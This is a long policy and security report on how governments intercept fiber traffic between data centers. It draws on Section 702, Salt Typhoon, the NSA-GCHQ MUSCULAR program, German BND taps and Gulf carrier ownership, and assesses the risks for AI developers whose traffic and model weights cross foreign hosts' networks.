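Section 702 expired at the end of June 12 this year because Congress failed to agree on a renewal. After several short extensions, lawmakers had seemed close to a three-year deal. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with a record of attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence, and Democrats who had supported renewal refused to vote for it.

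Collection continued because the 2008 act lets existing orders and directives run until their own expiry dates. The court's latest approval, from March 2026, is still secret. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, says it expires on March 17, 2027.

Some lawmakers feared that companies would refuse to cooperate with an expired law. In 2008, the surveillance court ruled that directives issued under the Protect America Act, a forerunner of Section 702, were still binding after that act had expired. In Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center expected the court to quickly reach the same answer this time and pointed out that a company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, agreed that the lapse was not a "horrific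 risk" but thought it irresponsible of Congress to accept any risk.

Supporters of the law want to restore it before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for acting now because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups have objected to using the defense bill. Negotiators hadn't settled the question as of November 18, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on December 4, reports no later decision.

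The biggest disagreement is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. A warrant rule would restrict only these searches, so it wouldn't reduce what the NSA takes from the cables or protect foreign companies and foreign chatbot users.

An actual end to Section 702 would matter more to foreigners. From March 2027, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be hard to show for an ordinary foreign company and harder for most of its customers, so Upstream could hardly continue in its present form. But in June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

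### Salt Typhoon and the carriers' own wiretaps

Once a carrier has equipment for copying its customers' traffic, other states can try to break into it. American carriers have had to build wiretapping systems into their networks since 1994, when Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. Police and the FBI use these systems with court orders.

In 2024, American officials discovered that a hacking group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into the country's telephone and internet carriers. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links the group to China's Ministry of State Security. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that its victims included AT&T, Verizon, Charter and Windstream, and that it sought phone records and intelligence on senior officials. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity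 agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had also copied information subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. In October, the press had reported that the hackers had access to the carriers' wiretap systems themselves.

This kind of access is valuable even without the content of any calls. A foreign intelligence service with a list of the numbers under surveillance would know which of its agents the FBI had found.

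The officials were describing police wiretaps, and there is no public evidence that Salt Typhoon reached the NSA's upstream equipment. The two systems may well be separate and protected differently. Still, upstream equipment is vulnerable in principle for the same reason. Nobody can hack an optical splitter remotely, but the machines that filter the copied traffic regularly need new selectors and have to send their results somewhere.

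*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government was warned four years ago that poor security in the national networks had created a "perilous" situation. T-Mobile escaped most of the damage from the Salt Typhoon hack because its staff spotted the intrusion early. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable.

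A data-center operator that assesses only its host state's legal powers will therefore miss some of the governments that could copy its traffic, because a foreign state may already have equipment inside the country. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a House investigation that found three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-center space and network connections in the United States. One carrier's network appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, though that alone doesn't prove the carrier took part in the hacking.

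## MUSCULAR: the tapped links between Google and Yahoo data centers

MUSCULAR was a joint NSA and GCHQ program that copied traffic on the private fiber links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. The agencies got the data without entering a data center, and both companies said they hadn't known about it. The Washington Post revealed the program on October 30, 2013, using documents from Edward Snowden (the Sun Journal reprinted the report). MUSCULAR is the closest documented case to what a host state could do to the links between an AI developer's sites.

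According to slides from the NSA (2013), the program started in July 2009 at a large access point in the United Kingdom. Its scanning equipment could take in 10 gigabits per second at first and 20 from May 2010. The higher rate equaled that of two of the 46 links that fed Tempora's buffers in 2012. The NSA and GCHQ chose the targets together, and the NSA planned to hand full control of the equipment to GCHQ.

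### Where the encryption stopped

In 2013, TLS, the protocol that encrypts data between two programs, protected a Gmail user's connection as far as a front-end server at the edge of Google's network. That server decrypted each request to read it and passed it to machines further inside. Those machines constantly copied account data to other data centers, to protect it from a failure at one site and to give users everywhere a quick response. The copies crossed long-distance fiber unencrypted. Google and Yahoo had each bought or leased thousands of miles of fiber for their exclusive use and believed these private networks were safe.

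A hand-drawn sketch on an NSA slide titled "Google Cloud Exploitation" shows the public internet meeting Google's internal network at the front-end server, with a smiley face and a note that encryption is "added and removed here!" Another note marks the traffic between data centers as "clear text", according to a New York Times report reprinted by business.mega.mu (2013). Two engineers with close ties to Google swore when the Post's reporters showed them the drawing.

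The EFF, a digital rights group, took the sketch as a sign that TLS worked, since the NSA had apparently found it easier to go around the encryption than to break it. That is a fair reading, though one sketch can't show how well the NSA could attack TLS elsewhere. Google's front-end servers still remove users' TLS encryption, as Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* explains, but Google now encrypts the data again before sending it on.

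The published slides don't identify the cable, so the main evidence that the agencies had reached private links is the kind of data they collected. Michael Hearn, a Google engineer, wrote in a post quoted in The Desk's *Google security techs on NSA hackers* (2013) that one slide showed "internal database replication traffic" from an anti-hacking system Hearn had worked on for over two years. Google has no reason to send such traffic outside its own network.

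### Why the NSA wanted a second way in

The NSA could already access Google and Yahoo accounts through PRISM, under rules the surveillance court had approved. Collecting data abroad gave it more freedom. Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that defines the intelligence agencies' basic powers, let it presume that anyone using a foreign data link was a foreigner, and the court had no jurisdiction over this collection. According to the Post, collecting internet content on such a scale would have been illegal inside the United States. John Schindler, a former NSA chief analyst who often defended the agency, thought the NSA had obvious reasons to avoid restrictions where it could. The NSA denied that it collected abroad to "get around" American law, or that it obtained "vast quantities" of Americans' data in this way.

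MUSCULAR also allowed broader searches. GCHQ let the NSA contribute 100,000 selectors, more than twice as many as the NSA was using in PRISM. In November 2010, GCHQ wrote that MUSCULAR and a related program called INCENSER sometimes supplied the NSA with data that no other source had.

Britain was the host state in MUSCULAR, and its partner was the companies' own government. An American AI developer with a site in an allied country therefore can't assume that the US government would object to a tap or warn the developer about it.

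### The unnamed carrier

An unnamed telecommunications provider gave the agencies access to the cables or switches, according to ITPro's *NSA intercepts data from Google and Yahoo servers*. Suspicion soon fell on Level 3, an American carrier whose fiber Google and Yahoo both used. When Perlroth and Markoff asked Level 3 for *NSA may have tapped data on cables* whether it had given the NSA or its foreign partners access to the two companies' data, it replied that it let governments see customer data only when the law of the country where the data was located required it to.

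That reply doesn't rule out cooperation, because British law could compel a carrier to help. Open Rights Group's *Passive Collection* (2020) lists Level 3 among the seven companies with GCHQ codenames. The list also includes Verizon, BT and Vodafone's cable business, which Perlroth and Markoff name as owners of cables that link data centers. The public record doesn't show which company it was.

The method is also unknown. Nicholas McKeown, a networking expert at Stanford, told the Times that the NSA could have used a clip-on device, a splitter or a remote login to a switch or router. A remote login takes no light out of the fiber, so a customer monitoring for signal loss would not have detected it.

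### Decoding traffic that only Google and Yahoo understood

Companies design internal traffic for their own machines, so standard tools for reading web pages and emails can't always decode it. GCHQ put everything from the tap into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. Custom NSA tools then unpacked the two companies' data formats, and filters selected the data the agency wanted. One filter was meant to remove the output of Google's web crawler, the program that collects pages for its search engine. As with Tempora, the equipment could also select traffic by blocks of internet addresses, whatever its format.

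In the 30 days before January 9, 2013, MUSCULAR sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters:

181,280,466 ÷ 30 ≈ 6 million records a day, or about 70 a second

A record could be metadata about one email or the content of a message, recording or video, so the figure doesn't show how many people were affected. The figure was small by the agencies' standards. An NSA chart for roughly the same month lists 14.1 billion records from INCENSER, which tapped a cable in Cornwall.

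The NSA kept much less content than the tap could deliver. According to notes for an NSA (2013) briefing, MUSCULAR was allocated 60 gigabytes a day in PINWALE, the agency's long-term content database. The equipment could take in 20 gigabits (2.5 gigabytes) per second, enough to reach that amount in 24 seconds.

### Yahoo's mailbox transfers

The briefing notes, dated February 28, 2013, describe a problem that Yahoo had unknowingly caused. Since July 2012, Yahoo had been moving entire email accounts in a proprietary format called Narchive. The NSA had built tools to decode the format, and it called getting attachments along with the mailboxes a "distinct advantage". But the mailboxes took up 15 of the 60 gigabytes a day, and many analysts complained that old mail was "diluting" their work.

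NSA staff checked the dates of about 10,000 messages from these transfers. About 5,800 were more than six months old, including 154 that were more than five years old. The staff proposed to stop forwarding the content of messages older than six months, which would free about 8.9 gigabytes a day. They pointed out that the NSA could get the same data from Yahoo on demand through a FISA order. For a known target, then, this part of the tap added little to what PRISM could already supply.

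The transfers strained a quota that the NSA had set for itself but did not overwhelm the database, and the agency expected to double the site's allocation that summer. Other bulky traffic also strained the quota. On one day in January 2012, address books made up 311,113 of MUSCULAR's 938,378 sessions, according to NSA's *Content Acquisition Optimization*. NSA's *SSO Collection Optimization Overview* describes a worse case, in which Yahoo's chat program sent so many status updates that the NSA stopped collecting on at least eight selectors within two weeks. Some targets escaped collection for a time because of software that they or their contacts used.

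An agency that stores the content it intercepts would need much more space for large model files than for mailboxes. The engineer's one-terabyte file would have used up nearly 17 days of MUSCULAR's allocation, though an agency that wanted model weights could raise the quota.

The proposed trimming also wouldn't have affected the extraction of metadata from the mailboxes, and the content would have stayed available for a while in storage at the tap. The Tempora documents don't show whether an agency would discard bulky data-center transfers and keep only a record of them, but the NSA proposed to do almost exactly that here.

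The transfers stood out mainly because the NSA could read them. It recognized Narchive by its format, and it could count the messages and check their dates. After seven months, it still didn't know why Yahoo was moving the accounts. The notes suggest that the users might have moved, or that Yahoo was backing up overseas data in the United States. The NSA also couldn't predict which account Yahoo would move next. An observer who could see only the size and timing of an encrypted transfer would have known even less, unless it had another source of information about what the company was doing.

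### The companies' answers

Google said it was "not aware of this activity" and gave no government access to its systems. Yahoo said it had not given the NSA access to its data centers, and a spokeswoman said it had not cooperated with any agency in such interception. These statements may well be true, since a carrier's fiber can be tapped without the customer's help. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, called the story "factually inaccurate" at a conference that day, but he was responding to a slightly garbled account of it. The security consultant Alex Stamos said the agencies were taking the data from "right outside" the data centers, and that there was no evidence they were breaking into servers.

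Google had suspected that the links between its data centers might be tapped, and began encrypting the traffic on them before the first Snowden stories appeared in June 2013. It sped up the work afterwards. Its security executives had no hard evidence of a tap, although by then MUSCULAR had been running for almost four years. Encrypting without waiting for proof was sensible, because a passive tap may never leave any.

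Yahoo encrypted these links later. It had announced no plan to do so when the Post's story appeared, but promised in November 2013 that it would. The Next Web's *Yahoo fully encrypts traffic between data centers* (2014) reports that Yahoo finished on March 31, 2014. Stamos, by then its head of security, announced the change. Microsoft was still considering a similar step in November 2013. It had reason to, because GCHQ had spent at least three years trying to reach traffic to and from the data centers of Google, Yahoo, Facebook and Microsoft's Hotmail.

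### What the cloud companies promise now

The big cloud companies now treat long-distance fiber as insecure. In an earlier version of its policy, Google explained that it can't guard its fiber links the way it guards its buildings. By the end of 2017, it was automatically encrypting internal traffic whenever that traffic left a site under the company's physical control (Google, 2017). Its current policy, last updated in April 2025, extends encryption to customer data within its networks generally. The exceptions include traffic between virtual machines that use external internet addresses, the very fast connections between chips inside Google's AI supercomputers, and the links between Google's data centers and a customer's own.

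According to Microsoft's *Encryption overview*, the company's cloud service, Azure, uses MACsec, which encrypts traffic between two directly connected devices, by default on all traffic within and between regions (groups of data centers in one area). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, encrypts everything on links outside its physical control and adds a second layer to most customer traffic between regions. In November 2025, AWS (2025) repeated that it encrypts all traffic between its data centers before the traffic leaves its secure facilities.

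The promised measures would have defeated the MUSCULAR tap as the documents describe it, but they leave several questions unanswered for a customer worried about a host state.

- Google's and Microsoft's policies refer to sites controlled by the company "or on behalf of" it. That could include a hall in somebody else's building, or a room at a landing station, where the local landlord must obey the host state.
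- AWS manages the keys for its traffic between regions. The policy doesn't explain whether staff in the host country could get at them under a government order.
- None of the companies promises to hide how much data a link carries, or when.

The promise may also not cover a customer's own connection to the cloud. Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* warns that traffic over ExpressRoute with private peering, a common type of private circuit into Azure, isn't currently encrypted. An AI developer that connected its offices or its own data center to Azure this way would repeat Google's 2013 mistake unless it added encryption itself.

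### The same tap on encrypted links

If Google and Yahoo had properly encrypted their links in 2009 and the agencies had tapped the same fiber, the NSA's tools could not have decoded the traffic. Filters looking for an email address inside a message would have found no matches, and analysts would have received no mailboxes or address books.

*Security at the Mercy of Advertising* (Soltani, 2014) offers some evidence of how much encryption matters. Soltani, who co-wrote the Post's story, cites an NSA slide showing 444,743 address books from Yahoo, 105,068 from Hotmail and 33,697 from Gmail. Soltani thinks the gap exists because Yahoo wasn't yet encrypting webmail connections by default. That probably explains much of it, but the services also had different numbers of users in the places the NSA was watching. The comparison also concerns users' connections rather than links between data centers.

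If the links had been encrypted, the agencies could still have seen how much traffic passed from hour to hour and, with some kinds of encryption, the internet addresses. But Yahoo's mailbox transfers might have been too small to pick out from the other traffic. The 15 gigabytes a day that the NSA stored averages 1.4 megabits per second, less than 0.01 percent of the tap's capacity. Yahoo may have moved far more mail than the NSA kept, which could have made the transfers easier to detect.

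If the links had been encrypted, the agencies would have needed another way to read the mail. They could have stored the encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later, or hacked the companies to steal keys, which carries a risk of discovery. The NSA could also have used PRISM, which had tighter rules.

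## Germany and the Gulf: other host states and their carriers

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), has copied internet traffic in Frankfurt since 2004, first at the carrier Deutsche Telekom and then at a large internet exchange. Lawsuits and a parliamentary inquiry have made much of this collection public. Far less is known about interception in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, where American companies are helping to build very large AI data centers and state investors own most of the main carriers. The most detailed account of cable tapping in the region concerns a British site in neighboring Oman.

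### Eikonal: a tap shared with the NSA

Between 2004 and 2008, the BND and the NSA ran a joint operation called Eikonal. *New details about the joint NSA-BND operation Eikonal* (2015) identifies its target as Deutsche Telekom's transit cables in Frankfurt, which carry traffic through Germany between other countries. Testimony to the parliamentary inquiry made clear that the tap was on a single Telekom fiber-optic cable, not at an internet exchange as DW's *NSA tapping cleared by Berlin?* (2014) had reported. The BND filtered the traffic and gave part of it to the NSA, which listed Eikonal under RAMPART-A, a program for accessing cables through foreign partner agencies.

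On December 4, 2014, the inquiry questioned Telekom's former chief executive, Kai-Uwe Ricke, and Eikonal's project leader, whom the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 26. Sitzung* (2014) identifies only as S. L. According to DW, S. L. testified that Telekom had doubted whether the tap was legal, but was convinced once the Chancellery, the head of government's office, approved it.

S. L. said the BND delivered data until the Americans "saw that we could not extract anything more for them". The NSA may have wanted more than foreign terrorists' emails. German newspapers reported in 2015 that some of the selectors the NSA had supplied concerned EADS, the European aerospace company now called Airbus, in which Germany had a large stake. A host state that shares its taps with an ally can end up helping it search for information about companies the host wants to protect.

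### The tap at the DE-CIX exchange

DE-CIX runs an exchange in Frankfurt where hundreds of networks hand traffic to one another, and calls it the largest in the world. According to a summary by Meister, a reporter for the German news site netzpolitik.org, DE-CIX representative Klaus Landefeld told the inquiry that the BND had tapped the exchange since 2009 as a replacement for Eikonal. He said the Chancellery had intervened several times and kept a parliamentary commission and the telecommunications regulator from investigating.

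The BND works at the exchange under official orders that DE-CIX must obey. According to DE-CIX (2020), these orders are based alternately on the G10 Act, which covers communications between Germany and other countries, and the BND Act, which covers communications between foreign countries. Neither law allows the BND to monitor purely domestic traffic, which also crosses the exchange, so the agency has to filter it out after copying.

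DE-CIX sued over the G10 orders in September 2016 and the BND Act orders in March 2018, arguing that the BND was illegally capturing domestic communications along with international ones. The Federal Administrative Court rejected the first suit on May 30, 2018, for reasons that would apply to most carriers. According to the headnotes of the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Urteil des 6. Senats vom 30. Mai 2018* (2018), the constitutional right to private communications belongs to the people communicating, and a company that transmits their messages can't invoke it. The company could challenge the order requiring it to help, but the court would not review the underlying surveillance order in that case. The company is not liable to its customers for the surveillance.

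Under the ruling, the exchange knows about the tap but can't contest it on its customers' behalf. The customers could invoke the right themselves, but they usually don't know that anyone has copied their traffic.

Thorsten Wetzling of the think tank interface says that in 2020 the BND was collecting 1.2 trillion internet transactions a day at DE-CIX. That is 30 times the number of items that GCHQ's Tempora program processed daily in 2012. The comparison is loose, because nobody has shown that the two agencies counted the same thing, and the BND presumably discarded most of what it collected.

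The two Frankfurt taps would capture different parts of an AI company's traffic. Exchanges mostly carry traffic between separate networks, such as a German internet provider's customers and a chatbot service. Links between a company's own sites normally run over leased wavelengths or dark fiber, which bypass the exchange's switches. A tap at a carrier, like Eikonal's, would be the better way to intercept traffic on those links.

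### What the 2020 judgment gave to foreigners

At the end of 2016, Germany's parliament authorized the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service, to monitor communications between foreigners on a large scale and without a specific reason for suspicion. Foreign complainants challenged the law, and on May 19, 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for them. The court held that the German state must respect basic rights outside its territory too (*Leitsätze zum Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 19. Mai 2020*, 2020). It found that at least the rights to private communications and press freedom protect foreigners abroad against German surveillance of their communications. It also found that lawmakers had deliberately treated these rights as unaffected, and so had broken a rule that a statute must name the basic rights it restricts.

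American law gives foreigners abroad no comparable constitutional protection against upstream collection. But the German court did not forbid bulk interception. It let the old rules stand until the end of 2021, as a summary by the Deutscher Bundestag notes, and left lawmakers considerable freedom to write new ones for foreign intelligence. The government introduced a bill in January 2021, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). The resulting law created an independent council to check surveillance orders in advance.

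The judgment helps an AI company's users more than the company itself. Germany's constitution extends basic rights to domestic legal persons, which the courts have read to include companies from other EU countries. An American corporation can't normally rely on these rights, though a subsidiary with its seat in Germany can. A transfer of model weights between two servers also has no obvious human participant whose privacy a court would protect.

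### The reform of November 2026

On October 8, 2024, the Constitutional Court found another of the BND's powers partly unconstitutional. This power allows the BND to intercept traffic between Germany and other countries to detect cyberattacks (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Strategische Inland-Ausland-Fernmeldeüberwachung durch den BND im Bereich der Cybergefahren teilweise verfassungswidrig*, 2024). The court allowed the existing rule to continue until December 31, 2026, at the latest.

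The government used the deadline to rewrite the law on all its intelligence services. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) gives growing espionage, above all by Russia, China and Iran, as the main reason. The government also wanted to depend less on tips from foreign services, such as American ones. The Bundestag passed the bill on November 13, 2026, by 308 votes to 190 with 71 abstentions, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). A German bill must also go to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and be signed by the federal president before it becomes law.

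*Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (Schantz, 2026), written for a civil liberties group, is the most useful analysis for a data-center operator. It assesses the draft bill that the interior ministry published in July. Parliament later amended the bill, so the details below may differ from the final law.

The draft lowers the BND's monitoring limit from 30% to 15% of network capacity. Schantz calls the limit ineffective because it is based on capacity rather than actual traffic. Even Germany's largest exchange normally uses no more than 15% of its capacity. If an exchange could carry 100 terabits per second but carried only 15, the BND could copy all of its traffic and stay within the limit. The limit also applies to all telecommunications networks taken together, so the BND could monitor more than 15% of any single network's capacity.

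Several other clauses matter to a foreign AI company:

- The BND could use metadata from communications between foreign countries whenever foreign intelligence work requires it, which is a low threshold. For traffic with one end in Germany, it would need a "substantial threat".
- The draft lists disruptive technologies among the indications of a substantial threat, and gives AI as an example. The BND could therefore argue that an AI developer's traffic was within its remit, though the draft also bans economic espionage.
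- The BND could pass unfiltered traffic to foreign services. An ally might then receive data that German analysts had never examined.

The draft also lets the BND secretly hack into a carrier in Germany if a foreign company controls it. The official reasoning is that a foreign parent might tell its subsidiary not to cooperate. The clause would cover both Vodafone and Telefónica's O2. Schantz doubts that such a crude assumption justifies hacking a company that the state could order to cooperate and fine if it refused, and warns that criminals or foreign powers might get in the same way. Salt Typhoon's intrusion into American carriers makes that a reasonable worry. A data-center operator that chooses a foreign-owned carrier could therefore face a higher risk of covert access.

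The last amendments to the intelligence reform improved protection for people such as lawyers and journalists and slightly strengthened oversight, according to *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* (Leisegang and Biselli, 2026). Experts still expect the reform to reach the Constitutional Court.

### Who owns the carriers in the Gulf

American policy has brought AI data centers to the Gulf on a scale that Germany doesn't have. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The main local partner is the Emirati company G42, and the American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up a company called Humain to build AI data centers with American chips.

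State investors also own most of the national carriers. In the UAE, an investment fund of the federal government holds 60% of e&, formerly Etisalat, and state investors hold most of its rival, du. Both companies run cable landing stations. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund is the majority shareholder of stc, the country's largest carrier, whose subsidiary center3 runs landing stations and data centers. The same fund therefore backs both the Saudi AI company and the carrier most likely to connect it to the rest of the world.

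State ownership of a carrier removes a source of resistance to interception. DE-CIX went to court against the German government, but a Gulf carrier that did the same would be suing its main shareholder. State ownership doesn't prove that a carrier copies its customers' traffic, and a government with the necessary legal powers doesn't need to own the carrier to get that traffic.

Saudi criminal procedure lets prosecutors investigating a crime order the monitoring of communications for ten days at a time, with renewals. Neither Gulf government has published rules for bulk intelligence collection like those in Germany and Britain, so outsiders can't tell what a carrier must hand over or who approves it.

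In 2009, the Emirati carrier Etisalat sent its BlackBerry customers a software update that the phones' manufacturer identified as a surveillance application. In August 2010, the UAE's regulator threatened to suspend BlackBerry services because the phones sent encrypted data straight to servers abroad, where Emirati law couldn't reach it. Saudi Arabia threatened a similar ban that month. Both countries let the service continue after talks with the manufacturer, but the terms remained secret. An AI company that encrypts everything leaving its campus would pose much the same problem for both governments, although they now have far more to lose from a quarrel with an American company.

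### What the security terms cover

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* reports that in late 2025 the United States approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Behind these requirements was a concern that the chips might reach China. The published descriptions of the requirements don't mention carriers, landing stations or limits on interception by the host state.

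The UAE and Saudi Arabia have proposed "digital embassies," in which a foreign government or company would control its data under its own country's laws instead of the host's. This could stop the host from ordering staff at the site to open a database. It might not cover the fiber outside the site, which the local carrier would still operate under local law. An agreement would have to mention the carriers' networks to protect traffic there.

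In August 2026, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warned that host governments may have powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. It added that even close allies have legal and intelligence frameworks that don't always fit American interests. Brookings plans to map how these powers vary by country. This work still has to be done more than a year after the deals, which suggests that host states' powers were not a major part of the public debate over the deals.

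### Seeb: a British site on Omani soil

A foreign state may collect the traffic instead of the host state. In June 2014, the journalist Duncan Campbell described a secret GCHQ base at Seeb, on Oman's northern coast, in *Revealed* (Campbell, 2014). He reported that GCHQ and the Omani government originally built the site to monitor satellites over the Middle East. After ministers approved an expansion of GCHQ's internet collection in 2009, he wrote, the site became the first of the agency's overseas cable-tapping centers, under the codename CIRCUIT.

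Seeb had access to nine undersea cables, according to Campbell. Its equipment copied the traffic into large searchable buffers, as Tempora did. Among GCHQ's other Omani sites, TIMPANI, near the Strait of Hormuz, was well placed for monitoring Iraq, and CLARINET, in the south, was well placed for monitoring Yemen.

The evidence is weaker than for Tempora or MUSCULAR because the article did not reproduce the GCHQ documents it relied on. When Wired UK asked whether Campbell had copies that proved the claims, Campbell declined to answer (*GCHQ's Middle East spy hub revealed*). The Independent had reported in 2013 that Britain had such a base in the Middle East, without saying where. The account is plausible and detailed, but it describes Seeb as it was more than twelve years ago, and there is no public confirmation that the site still works this way.

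If the account is right, an AI company assessing the risks of a Gulf site has to consider Britain, and the United States too, because GCHQ shares so much with the NSA. A promise from the host would also be less reassuring, since Oman could truthfully say that its own agencies weren't reading a company's traffic while an ally copied it from a building on Omani land.

### How the routes change who can see the traffic

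Five major cables cross the Strait of Hormuz close together on a narrow route through Omani waters, according to Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push*. This clustering is dangerous mainly because one accident or attack could cut several cables at once. For interception, the place where cables come ashore matters more, so a landing station at Seeb or elsewhere on the coast is more useful to Oman than its authority over the seabed route.

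Some Emirati traffic can bypass the Strait of Hormuz. Many of the UAE's international cables land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman, which a land link connects to Abu Dhabi. Traffic from there to Europe usually continues through the Red Sea and then crosses Egypt by land to the Mediterranean. The law firm Steptoe estimates that the Hormuz cables carry 1% of global internet traffic. About 17% passes through the Bab al-Mandeb Strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, including roughly 90% of communications between Europe and Asia. A state with access to the cables in Egypt could therefore see much more traffic than one with access only to the cables serving the upper Gulf.

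The 2026 war with Iran has made operators less willing to depend on these waters. Repair ships largely stopped working in the Gulf, and the builders of 2Africa, a cable around Africa, halted work on its Gulf branch. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE are financing land routes through Syria, Iraq and East Africa instead.

A land route avoids the straits but adds countries that can reach the fiber:

| Route from the UAE to Europe | Where a state could reach the traffic on land |
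|---|---|
| Fujairah, Red Sea, Mediterranean | UAE, Egypt, and any country where the cable lands on the way |
| Overland through Iraq | UAE, Saudi Arabia or Kuwait, Iraq, Turkey |
| Overland through Syria | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Syria, and the country where the next undersea cable lands |

The exact lists depend on how the operators build each route. An undersea cable, by contrast, can pass a country's coast without landing there.

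A customer that buys both kinds of route in case one is cut gets a more reliable connection but exposes its traffic to more governments. If a cable fails and the carrier moves the traffic to an overland backup, the data may start crossing Iraq or Syria without the customer having chosen that route. A contract that names the permitted backup routes would reduce that risk, though outages might then last longer.

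### Whether dependence restrains a host

No public evidence on Frankfurt, the Gulf carriers or Seeb shows anyone intercepting an AI developer's traffic. This is only weakly reassuring, because the Eikonal and Seeb disclosures describe programs from before today's AI companies mattered to governments, and the Gulf campuses are new. The case for taking the risk seriously rests on the states' capabilities and incentives.

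The case for trusting a friendly host is commercial. The UAE and Saudi Arabia want to diversify their economies beyond oil and need American chips and software to do it. CSIS describes the relationship as "asymmetric interdependence": Washington relies on the Gulf for rapid expansion and supplies the advanced technology in return. A host caught copying an American company's traffic could lose its export approvals, and other foreign companies might leave. American pressure has worked before, when G42 gave up its Chinese technology to satisfy Washington.

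That argument depends on the host expecting to get caught. If V is the value of the copied traffic to the host, L is what exposure would cost it, and p is the probability of exposure, a purely self-interested host would copy when:

V > p × L

Suppose the host would lose $20 billion in chips and investment if it were caught tapping the cables, and a secret tap had a 1% chance of being discovered. The expected cost would be $200 million. These figures are invented, but they show how a low chance of detection can make even a very large penalty affordable.

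The known cases suggest that p is low, at least for several years. Eikonal started in 2004 and became public in 2014. MUSCULAR ran for more than four years before the press revealed it, and Seeb for about five. Leaks and reporters exposed these programs, and no customer found a tap. The sample is also biased toward exposure because it includes only taps that someone revealed.

L is harder to estimate from these cases. The NSA took part in Eikonal, so Washington had no reason to punish Germany for it, and the BND went on to intercept traffic at DE-CIX. A Gulf government that copied an American AI company's traffic on its own, or passed it to China, would probably face a much angrier response. But companies' threat to leave becomes less believable as they invest more. Brookings says that moving this infrastructure would be costly and that hosts may gain leverage over American decisions. CSIS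 notes that China remains an alternative supplier.

Encryption reduces V because the host gets only metadata now and a chance of reading the content later. That might justify the small cost of storing some records, but not a serious risk of losing the campus. The host's dependence is therefore likely to deter it much more from actions the tenant would notice, such as seizing servers or demanding keys, than from quietly copying the traffic that passes through its carriers.

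The United States could try to raise p. A 2024 article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, suggested that Washington might demand on-site reviews and security commitments from host governments in exchange for chips. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher interviewed for the article, noted that American agencies are less able to investigate theft abroad than at home. Reviews of a campus would help protect the servers and the rooms where the cables enter. Inspectors would also need access to the carrier's network to find a splitter at a landing station or in an amplifier hut.

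## What TLS, IPsec, MACsec and optical encryption hide and leave visible

A host state that has tapped a fiber can use only what the encryption leaves readable. Operators protect data-center traffic with four main kinds of encryption. TLS encrypts the data that one program sends to another. IPsec, as companies normally use it between sites, encrypts whole internet packets, including their addresses. MACsec encrypts the contents of the Ethernet frames that carry those packets over a single connection. Optical-layer encryption encrypts the continuous bit stream that transmission equipment sends into the fiber. The lower layers hide more, but they often protect a shorter stretch of the route, because a device along the way may have to decrypt the data before forwarding it.

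To compare them, suppose the engineer's program sends the first 16,384 weights of a model, one byte each, over a tapped 100-gigabit-per-second link.

### The piece without encryption

The server's operating system cuts the piece into packets. If a packet holds up to 1,400 bytes of data and 40 bytes of headers, the piece needs twelve packets: eleven of 1,440 bytes and one of 1,024. The headers contain the internet addresses of the two servers, port numbers that identify the programs, and a running count of the bytes sent. The network card then puts each packet into an Ethernet frame, which adds the hardware addresses of the devices at the two ends of that particular cable. A tap on the cable captures all of this, along with the weights.

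Encryption protocols also authenticate data. The sender attaches a short check value, and the receiver rejects the message if anything the check covers has changed. Authentication stops a state from altering a covered field unnoticed, but it doesn't hide the field from a state that only copies the traffic.

### TLS 1.3: record lengths and the server name

The current version of TLS is 1.3. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) updated its specification in July with mostly minor changes. TLS divides data into records of up to 16,384 bytes, so the piece fits exactly into one record.

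Each record begins with five readable bytes: a type code that is always 23, an obsolete version number, and the record's length. The encrypted part contains the weights, one byte giving the record's true type, and any padding. The usual cipher, AES-GCM, adds a 16-byte check value, which covers the readable header as well. The length field for the piece is therefore:

16,384 + 1 + 16 = 16,401

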